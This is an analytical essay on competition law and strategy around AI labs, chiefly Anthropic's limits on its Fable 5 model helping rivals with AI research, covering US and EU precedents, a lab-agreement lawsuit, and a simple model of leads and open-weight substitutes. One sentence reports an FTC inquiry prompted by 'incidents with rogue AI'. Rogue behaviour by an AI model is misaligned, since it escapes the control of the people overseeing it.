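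The U.S. Supreme Court kept this exception narrow in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications statute required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor sued because Verizon was sharing it badly. The Court rejected the claim and distinguished *Aspen Skiing* on three grounds. Verizon had never dealt with these rivals voluntarily. The statute set a price based on cost, so the Court could infer nothing about Verizon's motives from its reluctance to sell at that price. Verizon also did not sell these parts of its network to the public, whereas the ski company refused its rival a ticket that any tourist could buy.

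The Court also warned more generally that companies may invest less if they expect to have to share the results, that judges are poorly placed to set prices and terms, and that forcing competitors to negotiate can help them collude. Daniel Shulman, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *Refusals to Deal* that *Trinko* and a later decision cast serious doubt on the older limits on monopolists.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), that court applied the exception only if three things are true:

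1. The company ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing.
2. Its only conceivable reason was to sacrifice short-term gains for higher profits later, once it had excluded competitors.
3. It already sells the product to other, similar customers.

The second condition is very hard to meet. As long as safety is one conceivable reason for the refusal, a plaintiff can't show that excluding competitors was the only one. Many critics of the June limit on Fable 5 suspected that Anthropic had mixed motives, which would protect the company under this test.

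Most plaintiffs would lose before a court considered any of this, because they must first show that the company has monopoly power. Courts usually start with its market share. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Fifth Circuit rarely finds monopolisation below 70%, the Third Circuit has required significantly more than 55%, and the Eleventh Circuit considers 50% or less inadequate as a matter of law. A claim of attempted monopolisation can succeed with a smaller share if the company is dangerously close to a monopoly, but the Fourth Circuit said in 1992 that courts should usually reject such claims against companies with 30 to 50% of the market.

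The closest American precedent is a lawsuit that a group of states brought against Facebook. In 2013 the company had announced that it would not let outside apps connect to its platform if they copied its core functions. According to a case summary by NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general, the trial court held that a general policy of denying competitors access to Facebook's programming interface did not itself violate Section 2. The court separately considered claims about competitors whose existing access Facebook had withdrawn, but found that the states had brought them too late. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023).

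ITIF's *Amicus Brief in the Matter of State of New York et al* (2022), from a technology policy think tank, defended Facebook by arguing that it did not want to help rivals replicate its core functions or to share its intellectual property, especially for free. A lab could say much the same about rival model builders, but the argument would be weaker because they pay for every request. A lab that turns away paying customers gives up sales, which Facebook could not have done by refusing apps that paid nothing, so the lab's position is a little closer to the ski company's.

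### Agreements between labs

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies, and a plaintiff can win under it without showing that any of them has a monopoly. If three labs each have a third of the market and one refuses to help rival model builders, those builders can turn to the other two, but not if all three agree to refuse. A lab that may lawfully withhold a capability on its own can therefore break the law by agreeing with another lab that both will withhold it.

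Safety is a poor defence for such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had forbidden its members to discuss prices with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A defendant can justify a restraint by arguing that it makes a market more competitive, but not by arguing that less competition would make the market safer.

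A 1986 case is closer to an agreement to withhold a capability. A group of Indiana dentists had agreed not to give insurers their patients' X-rays, saying insurers would misuse them and patients would get worse care. The Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that the agreement was illegal. Each dentist could have decided alone whether to send the X-rays, but their agreement kept insurers from finding a dentist who would.

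The first lawsuit to test these ideas on AI labs is under way. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages.

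The complaint relies on public statements and contains no internal documents. It starts with a September 12 essay in which Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no need to wait for an exemption before starting. According to Stan, OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

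Stan also notes that the complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. It doesn't need to after *Professional Engineers*. The companies' better defence is probably that, although several executives publicly agree that slowing down would be good, they have not yet agreed to do anything.

The suit is about the pace of development, and nobody has accused the labs of agreeing to restrict help with AI R&D. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their services to build competing models, but similar terms don't prove an agreement, since each company has its own reasons for them. Labs can also work together on safety without deciding jointly whom to serve. Sharing reports of a new jailbreak carries much less risk than meeting to decide which rivals are too careless to have a strong model. Each lab should make that decision separately and record its reasons.

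### Abuse of dominance in the European Union

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Dominance is roughly the power to act without worrying much about competitors or customers, and it requires a smaller market share than monopoly does under US law. EU law presumes dominance at a 50% share unless there are exceptional circumstances, and the European Commission considers it unlikely below 40%. EU courts upheld a finding of dominance against British Airways at just under 40%, one of the lowest shares at which they have done so.

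A dominant company can still refuse access to something it built for itself. The leading case is *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network, the only one that covered the country. The Court of Justice said that a refusal would be an abuse only if it met three conditions:

1. It would be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
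2. It had no objective justification.
3. The network was indispensable, with no real or potential substitute.

The small newspaper could use the post or sell through shops and kiosks. It also had to show that a second delivery network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as its competitor, so being too small to afford one did not help its case.

In February 2025 the Court decided that this test does not apply to every platform. SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025) gives the facts of the case. In 2018 the energy company Enel X launched JuicePass, an Italian app that helps drivers find and reserve charging stations for electric cars. Enel X asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

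Drivers could use JuicePass on their phones, so Android Auto was convenient for Enel X but hardly indispensable. The Court held that this did not matter. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the Court distinguished a network that a company builds for its own use, as in *Bronner*, from a digital platform created for others to use. In *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms*, lawyers at Skadden conclude that a dominant company that opens an asset to third parties and later hinders some of them is likely to be acting unlawfully.

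According to IEU Monitoring's *EU Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), which reproduces the Court's announcement, Google could still have justified its refusal on the grounds that connecting the app would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or that no template existed for that kind of app. But the lack of a template is not always enough, because a dominant platform may have to create one in return for appropriate payment, according to Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025).

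Under *Android Auto*, EU law may treat a lab more leniently for keeping its best model from everyone outside than for selling it with one restriction, although the second policy gives outsiders far more. A model that only staff use looks like the newspaper's delivery network in *Bronner*, so an outsider would probably have to pass that case's strict test to get access. A model on general sale looks more like Android Auto, so a dominant lab that restricts some of the model's users is easier to challenge.

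### A lab with a third of the market

Suppose a lab accounts for a third of all frontier model sales to outside customers. Anyone can buy its best model, but when a company that builds rival models sends a request, the lab routes it to an older model. A startup training its own frontier model complains in both jurisdictions.

The two sides would first argue about how to define the market. Competition authorities often test a proposed market by asking whether a single company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by a small amount, usually 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow and has to include whatever they would switch to. When the price rises by a fraction *x* and the profit margin is *m*, the increase is profitable only if sales fall by less than *x* ÷ (*x* + *m*). With a 5% increase and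 a margin of 60%, the limit is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or 7.7%. If more than 7.7% of frontier model sales would move to older or openly available models, those belong in the market too.

The lab would want the market to be as broad as possible, and the startup would want it narrow. The table shows how much depends on this. The lab's share is a third in the middle row, as in the example, and the other two figures are invented:

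| Market | Lab's share | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paid AI models, including older and open ones | 20% | No monopoly power | Not dominant |
| Frontier models on sale to outsiders | 33% | No monopoly power, and a claim of attempt would usually fail | Dominance unlikely |
| Models on sale that are good enough for frontier AI R&D | 60% | Close, but probably too low | Dominance presumed |

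The startup's one good argument for the narrowest market is that authorities can define a market around a group of customers if the seller can identify them and treat them worse than others. Most customers might switch to an older model, but that doesn't protect the few who need the best one. The lab can identify rival model builders, because it has built a system to do so.

A share of 60% might still not be enough in California, because the Ninth Circuit has said that courts generally look for about 65%. Market share can also be misleading when products change every few months. A lab with 60% of sales in June may have 30% in September if a competitor releases a better model, so the startup would need evidence that the lead was likely to last.

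The startup's case is weakest on substitutes. Two-thirds of the market is open to it, as are the lab's older model and any open model the startup can run itself. These substitutes would defeat the case under *Bronner*, which requires the startup to show that the lab's model is indispensable. The startup wouldn't have to show this under *Android Auto*, but the substitutes still make it harder to prove that the lab is dominant.

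The startup would also have to show harm to competition, not just to itself. Suppose the restriction delays its first model by five weeks. If four other companies are still competing, customers may never notice. The harm would be greater if the lab's model speeds up work on its successor so much that a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. Evidence of this compounding would best support the startup's case, but most of it is in the lab's private records. In a lawsuit, the startup could ask the court to order the lab to produce them.

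The two jurisdictions would treat the lab's justification very differently. US courts give considerable weight to any plausible legitimate reason, such as safety, limited computing capacity, or the wish not to train the lab's own competitors. But the Ninth Circuit once upheld a jury's finding that such a reason was a pretext, after Kodak stopped selling spare parts to independent repair companies. Kodak said it was protecting its intellectual property, but some of the parts had no patents. A lab would be in a similar position if it cited safety but its internal emails were only about market share.

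In the EU, a dominant company has to prove its justification, and a claim that its rivals are careless would probably fail. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns tried to keep other companies' nails out of its tools, saying that they were unsafe. The court ruled that it is not a dominant company's role to remove products it considers dangerous on its own initiative, because that is the job of public authorities. The lab in the example does something similar when it slows a rival because it expects the rival's future model to be unsafe. Under *Android Auto*, security is a valid reason only when the threat is to the platform itself. The lab could use that to justify blocking distillation or attempts to break its safeguards, but a question about a training run doesn't endanger the model that answers it.

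The lab could not justify its refusal on technical grounds either. Google would have had to do extra work to make JuicePass run on Android Auto. The lab's model can already answer the startup's questions and does so for the lab's own staff, and the lab had to do extra work to stop it from answering the startup.

The scope of the restriction also matters. If the lab downgrades every request from a rival, including questions about payroll software and office leases, safety can't explain the policy. Limiting only AI research requests fits the safety argument much better, particularly if careful rivals can earn an exemption.

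If the lab has a third of the market, the startup's case is therefore weak in both the United States and the EU. American law would protect the lab even if it had somewhat more market power, because its motives would only have to be partly legitimate. EU law protects it mainly because it isn't dominant. A lab whose share rises from 33% to 55% could go from almost no legal risk in the EU to serious risk without changing its policy, so it should recheck its position after each major release.

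Hiding the downgrade would create a separate problem, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, whatever the company's market share. A customer who pays for one model and unknowingly gets a weakened version has a simpler complaint than a rival who must prove a monopoly. Anthropic disclosed its hidden limit in the system card, which would have helped its defence, but a regulator could reasonably ask how many customers read such a long document.

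### Bans on competing products and the cut-offs of 2025

A contract that forbids customers from building competing models is an agreement, so both Section 1 and Section 2 can apply to it. Courts are much more tolerant of agreements between a supplier and its customer than of agreements between competitors. They ask how much of the market the term closes to rivals, and rarely object if that share is under about 40%. The ban in Anthropic's terms also leaves customers free to buy from other labs and to build a competing model without using Claude.

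A broader ban would be riskier. If a lab with a large market share sold its best model only to companies that promised not to buy from its competitors, or not to build models at all, a court would examine that condition much more closely than a simple refusal. Facebook once told app developers that their apps could not link to, promote or redirect users to "any app on any other competing social platform". Facebook won the resulting case, but Paul, Weiss (2023), a law firm, explains that the appeals court analysed the policy as exclusive dealing, in which a supplier discourages its customers from doing business with its competitors. The U.S. Department of Justice likewise left conditional refusals out of its discussion because they raise "very different competitive concerns".

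In the EU, an exemption from the ban on anticompetitive agreements covers most agreements between suppliers and customers if neither has more than 30% of its market. The lab in the example has a third of its market, so it falls just outside the exemption. This doesn't make its terms illegal, but the lab would have to assess individually whether they breach the ban.

A company takes a bigger legal risk by withdrawing a customer's access than by never granting it. The ending of an earlier arrangement was central to *Aspen Skiing*, and the court in *Android Auto* warned against hindering users of an open platform. Anthropic withdrew access from existing customers twice in 2025.

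In June of that year, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, a startup that makes a coding tool, said it had less than five days' notice. Reports said that OpenAI was about to buy the startup. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access in July.

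In August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which breached the ban on building competing products. It said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI said testing other companies' models was standard practice and that it was disappointed, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

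Both cut-offs ended a voluntary and presumably profitable relationship, and in both cases Anthropic went on selling the same product to others. That satisfies two of the Ninth Circuit's three conditions. The claims would probably still have failed, because Anthropic was far from a monopoly and had another conceivable reason for each decision, a shortage of computing capacity in Windsurf's case and a breach of contract in the other. Windsurf would have had the better case, because Anthropic did not accuse it of breaking any rule and acted on a purchase that had not happened.

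The Fable 5 limit is easier to defend on this point because it applied from the model's first day on sale, so nobody lost help that Fable 5 had previously given them. A court might look at Anthropic's longer relationship with researchers, who had used earlier Claude models for the same work, but Anthropic continued to sell them one of those models, Opus 4.8.

### What regulators have said

As of early December 2026, no public complaint, investigation or official statement appears to address whether limits on help with AI R&D break competition law. Authorities often investigate in private before announcing anything, so their silence does not mean they approve of the limits.

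Officials have mostly focused on other parts of the industry. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026) reported that in April the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was "very carefully monitoring" the inputs to AI. Frontier models are increasingly used to build the next ones, but the commission does not seem to have treated models as inputs. The same month, in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted American AI to be a global giant, but without unlawful collaboration and information-sharing between companies.

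The FTC then opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on September 30. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as the first major American regulatory action after a series of incidents with rogue AI. The inquiry concerns risks to consumers, so it could conceivably cover a hidden downgrade, but nothing suggests that it has.

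Officials have been openly hostile to the labs' request for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and protection from antitrust law. The administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A lab that defended an access limit on safety grounds would probably meet the same suspicion, even though it needs no exemption to act alone.

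One reason for the lack of complaints may be that few of those affected could easily bring one. The largest rivals have their own strong models and use similar contract terms, so if they won a case against Anthropic, the ruling could be used against them. Academics usually have no competing product and would struggle to show harm to a market. The best plaintiff would be a startup like the one in the example, but it may prefer to spend its money on chips rather than a lawsuit.

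### Relying on a model that can change

The fairness objections don't depend on market share. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world "to work in my professional domains". He thought Anthropic's actions were well within its rights, and he called the visible biology and cybersecurity limits intellectually consistent. He objected that a tool's maker can take part of it away after people have organised their work around it.

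Anthropic's best reply is that it took nothing away. Fable 5 was a new product, its limits were documented from the start, and researchers could keep using the previous model. Customers have no general right to the next version of a product on terms they like. Companies often withdraw features and change prices, and a seller that could never do so would release new products more slowly.

This reply works for the visible limit but not for the hidden one, because people can only plan around a restriction if they know when it applies. It is also less convincing for Windsurf, which had built a business on Claude and had only a few days to adjust. A lab can answer most of Lambert's objection with little trouble, and without having to help a rival, by publishing the scope of a limit before it takes effect, giving existing customers a few months' notice, and keeping the old version available in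 the meantime.

### One company deciding who may do science

In Goldman's article, Behnam Neyshabur objected that concentrating these abilities in one company slows down science. Another concern is the company's authority over other people's research. Research agencies and ethics boards already decide which experiments may go ahead, but they have rules, give reasons and usually allow appeals, whereas a classifier only assigns a category. The company behind the classifier also does the same research, so it is judging its own competitors. This part of Dean Ball's charge of monopolistic behaviour holds even if Anthropic has no monopoly and is sincere about safety.

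The best defense of unequal access is that sellers are free to choose their customers. A company that declines to help with a project doesn't forbid it, because researchers can still use another lab's model, use an open one, or rely on their own skills, as they all did a few years ago. The alternative would be to force companies to work on projects they believe are dangerous, and few people would want that in biology. Someone also has to decide who gets a powerful tool, and only the seller can do that until governments set up a body for it.

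The strength of this answer depends on what else researchers can get. As long as several companies sell comparable models, a refusal by one is an inconvenience. If one model were a year ahead, or if every lab independently adopted the same limit, researchers without access could no longer do some kinds of work. Competition law would do little about the second case because the labs would not have agreed on anything, though the result would be just as unfair to the researcher.

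A university group that wants to understand how pretraining works also has a stronger complaint than a developer with billions of dollars, which can train its own model and has refused its competitors the same help. Yet competition law gives the university group almost no protection. Letting researchers appeal to an independent panel would answer much of the objection, and the company could still refuse to serve direct competitors.

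Labs sometimes defend restrictions as a way to protect trade secrets. This defense justifies restricting only answers that contain a lab's private methods, which a lab has good reason to worry about if it trained the model on its own code. Much of what Fable 5 can explain about distributed training presumably comes from published papers and public code, and the company protects no secret by refusing to explain those to a student.

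### Models built on other people's work

The last objection is that AI companies benefited from open research but now restrict how outsiders can use their models for research. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone could use it. Anthropic and its competitors built on that paper and thousands of others, along with free software that volunteers and other companies maintain. A scientist who wants to add to this work may now be unable to use the best tool for it.

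Other contributors never agreed to share anything. The Next Web (2026) reports the criticism that Anthropic trained Claude on scraped copyrighted text and only later began policing what others extract from Claude. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, which requires no permission from the authors, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. It is awkward for Anthropic to forbid others to learn from Claude after arguing that it could train on books without permission.

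The labs can reply that researchers who publish openly do so without conditions, and that nobody expects a drug company to give competitors free use of its laboratories because it has read their papers. Google could have kept the Transformer secret, or used its patent on the design to charge for licences, but it let others build closed products with it for free. Most free software licences also allow commercial use with few conditions. Anthropic added a great deal of its own, including computing power and its staff's work, and it publishes much of its safety research.

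The grievance over the copyrighted text belongs to its authors, and helping another lab build a model would do nothing for them. Rival developers are badly placed to complain on the authors' behalf, since most of them trained their own models on similar material.

But the reply is weaker against academics and open-source developers, who gave their work away partly because they expected others in the field to do the same. They have no legal claim, but a company that wants them to keep publishing has a practical reason to give something back. It could give vetted academics the unrestricted model for research they promise to publish, or release its own training methods once they are too old to give it an advantage. Either would benefit the people whose work it used without helping a well-funded competitor much.

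## Anticipating how rivals respond

A lawful access limit can still backfire, because the developers it holds back will react. Supporters expect a limit to slow those developers down, giving the leading company time to be careful without losing its lead. Critics expect the leader's advantage to grow until it frightens its rivals. They expect the rivals to then spend more, test less and hurry, and the leader to hurry to stay ahead.

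Which prediction comes true depends on how much the leader's model would have helped its followers, how good their substitutes are, and what the leader does with a longer lead.

### The arithmetic of a lead

A simple model can put rough sizes on these effects. It counts progress in years at the old pace, so 1.0 is the progress Anthropic's models made in a year before the recent acceleration. The leader moves at 1.9, which is METR's main estimate for Anthropic. The other numbers are assumptions. Followers move at 1.5 if they can use the leader's model for AI R&D and at 1.2 if they can't, and the leader starts 0.3 ahead. After one year, the lead is 0.3 plus the leader's speed minus the followers' speed:

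| Followers' situation | Followers' speed | Lead after a year | Time they need to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can use the leader's model | 1.5 | 0.7 | 5.6 months |
| They can't, and have no good substitute | 1.2 | 1.0 | 10 months |
| They can't, but find a good substitute | 1.45 | 0.75 | 6.2 months |

The lead more than doubles even if the leader shares its model, because followers are slower in every row. Denying them the model adds another 0.3, but only 0.05 if they find a good substitute.

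The frontier moves 1.9 in all three rows, so if the leader carries on as before, the restriction doesn't delay the most dangerous models. It only changes how long the leader could stop completely before followers caught up. The last column gives that time, assuming the followers kept up their speed.

The leader could also slow down from the start. To keep its lead at 0.3, it would have to move as fast as its followers, which means 1.5 if they have its model and 1.2 if they don't. Withholding the model therefore lets a cautious leader slow the frontier further. But if followers have a good substitute, the leader could slow only to 1.45, barely below the 1.5 it would need if they had its model.

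The critics' prediction also depends on the companies' speeds responding to each other. Suppose that followers who lose access buy more chips and cut back on testing, raising their speed from 1.2 to 1.35, and that the leader responds by speeding up from 1.9 to 2.0. The lead after a year is then 0.95. Followers are still slower than they would have been with the leader's model, but the frontier has moved further than it would have without the restriction.

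### Evidence for the lead and the speeds

The starting lead of 0.3 is close to the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, which Brinton calculated in *If it's not safe for the public* from METR's chart for late February to late September 2026. That gap was 5 AECI points, or 0.32 years at the old pace. A rival whose best model only matches Anthropic's best public one therefore starts about 0.3 behind. A rival with a strong unreleased model may be closer.

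It is harder to find evidence for the followers' speeds, because they depend on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's guess was about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and Tadepalli attributes part of the speedup to that extra computing power. The calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

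speed of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

By this formula, a follower with no extra chips needs AI to multiply its research labour by about 2.1 to move at 1.5, and by about 1.4 to move at 1.2. In the simple model, denial therefore reduces followers' effective labour by a third. That assumption would be plausible if the alternatives were much weaker than the leader's model, but not if they were only slightly weaker.

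The formula also suggests that chips matter more than access to the leader's model. With equal labour, a developer with a tenth of the leader's research compute would move at about 35% of the leader's speed (0.1<sup>0.45</sup>). Losing access to the model would slow a follower by only a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.2. Tenfold differences in compute can occur. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

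Yet some developers with far fewer chips stay within months of the frontier, which the formula alone would not predict. One likely reason is that a follower can copy the leader by reading published research, hiring people who know the methods and distilling the leader's outputs, which takes fewer resources than discovering everything itself. The further ahead the leader gets, the more there is to copy, so a real lead may grow more slowly than the one in the table.

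### Open-weight models as substitutes

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of models whose weights anyone can download by finding, for each one, the first day a public closed model reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

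Anthropic released Fable 5 and restricted its help with AI research on June 9, 177 days before December 3. Outsiders can now download Ergo, which has roughly the same overall score, and run it on their own computers without Anthropic's classifiers. On this measure, the June limit could have kept that level of ability from them for six months at most. But the score covers many subjects, and Ergo may be better or worse than Fable 5 at AI R&D.

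Followers compete with a lab's internal models as well as its public ones. The best open model is about three months behind Anthropic's public models, which are about two months behind its internal ones, so it is about five months behind what Anthropic's staff can use.

Other measures give longer lags than Raschka's 93 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. By Mozilla's fit, closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla campaigns for open software and might be expected to favour a small gap, which makes its longer estimate more convincing. The gap is wider still in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model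 on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A substitute can be useful without matching the leader's model. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Much AI research consists of such tasks. For developers who can run these models on a large scale, 1.45 is probably more accurate than 1.2. This could change if models take over more of the research, because a few months' difference in ability might then determine whether a model can run a project alone.

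Open model releases give mixed evidence about whether the lead is growing. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public in November 2026. But if the frontier moved 1.9 times as fast in 2026 as in 2024, the gap grew from 0.19 to 0.33 years of progress at the 2024 pace. Followers may therefore be falling further behind in ability even though their lag in days has barely changed. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, and Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

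Labs with strong closed models, such as OpenAI and Google, lose even less from a limit on Claude than users of open models do. But their contracts also forbid customers from building competing models, so a startup that loses Claude can't simply switch to one of theirs. If every leading lab enforced its ban with a classifier, open models would be the startup's main alternative.

### The turn to open models after June

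The US government's release limits of June 2026 gave an early indication of what customers do when they lose access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that use of open Chinese models had surged in the preceding weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Several of the top models in OpenRouter's usage rankings were Chinese.

The limits were not the only cause of the surge, which Axios linked to customers' efforts to cut their AI bills. The figures cover every kind of use, so they don't show what developers used to build new models. They do show that many customers could switch quickly, and a customer who switched for a lower price has less reason to come back when the restriction ends.

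Switching can also strengthen the developers that a restriction is meant to slow. The maker of the substitute gets more users, more bug reports and some of the revenue, although other companies can host an open model without paying its maker much. By August, according to Cloutier and colleagues, one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

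David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that limits on American models could undercut the strategy of beating China through innovation. Axios raised the related concern that American labs would have to slow down while Chinese labs would not. Both warnings concerned government limits on all use of a model. They apply less to a classifier that blocks only AI R&D requests, since most customers never trigger it and so have no reason to leave.

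In the United States, Anthropic's June limit on Fable 5 gave people who build open models another argument for their work. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic's actions had "galvanized a unanimous motivation and concern" among his peers. Nvidia had released its first flagship open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the week before, so the limit can't have caused that release.

The movement grew over the summer for other reasons too. The Trump administration considered restricting open models, and Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, as Masnick (2026) recounts on Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed the letter after a few days, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it, and a major American lab went back to publishing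 weights.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the limit on Fable 5. Still, a developer that restricts its model should expect some of the people it turns away to build an alternative, and should not base its policy on the substitutes available when the limit starts.

### Fear of a hidden leader

The critics' prediction depends on what followers believe about the leader. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) argued that a company whose model speeds up research benefits from keeping the model to itself, because selling it would help competitors catch up. This incentive gets stronger as models improve. If followers expect the leader to act on this incentive, they will suspect that it has a better model than the ones it sells, but they won't know how much better.

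Rivals can't test a model that a lab keeps in-house, so they have to guess more about what it can do than they would with a restricted model on sale. METR's chart of Anthropic's internal models reduced this uncertainty, but Anthropic's redactions left much of it in place. Secrecy that protects a lab's lead may therefore also cause rivals to overestimate that lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead already encourages others to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei defends that pursuit as part of a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and uses competition for staff and customers to get other companies to adopt them. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company and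 that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place or a tie for first.

The June limit probably did not make the largest labs hurry much. They were already competing hard, and a company buying all the chips it can get has little room to speed up. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, described the competition to Axios as a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging". A frightened lab might find it easier to save time on testing and security than to speed up its research. In that case, followers' measured speed would hardly change, but their models would become more dangerous.

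Fear doesn't always lead to a race. In September, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined Amodei's call to slow down. They gave up little by saying so, and none of them had to slow down alone. But their statements suggest that at least some followers would prefer an agreement to a race if they could trust everyone to keep it.

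### Spending a lead on safety

In the simple model, a longer lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. Current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to show researchers what can go wrong.

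Restricting access is unlikely to give the leader enough of a lead to pause for long. If the leader stopped completely, followers in the model would catch up after 10 months even without a good substitute for the restricted AI, and after about six months with one. To stay ahead, the leader would have to resume work before they caught up.

The three steps in Amodei's September essay rely mostly on agreement between companies and governments, rather than on one company keeping a lead. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second is for companies in democratic countries to set common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is for governments to coordinate worldwide. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader doesn't need a longer lead to be careful, and much of the safety argument for denying rivals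 its model disappears.

In November, Anthropic added steps that do slow its own work, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. At 1.9 years of progress per year, 14 days is about 0.07 years of progress. If Anthropic loses all of that, the loss is about a quarter of the 0.3 years that denial adds when followers have no substitute, and more than the 0.05 years it adds when they have a good one. But Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the loss is probably smaller.

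The six-week delay to pretraining was also voluntary. According to Lotz, Amodei said no security incident had caused it. Johnson quotes him as saying that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Tying the delay to this progress is more useful than setting a fixed date, but outsiders would need to know what Anthropic would count as satisfactory.

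In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control of its AI, six waits would delay that point by only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, but Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt one without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

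Amodei argues that stopping would leave the technology to others, including authoritarian states. The strength of this argument depends partly on how much of its lead the United States can safely give up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the country may lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. Its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, and this matters more as AI does more of the research, because extra chips can run extra AI researchers. Parrack also considers how the argument could be wrong, for instance if export controls fail or if China pools its chips and American companies can't.

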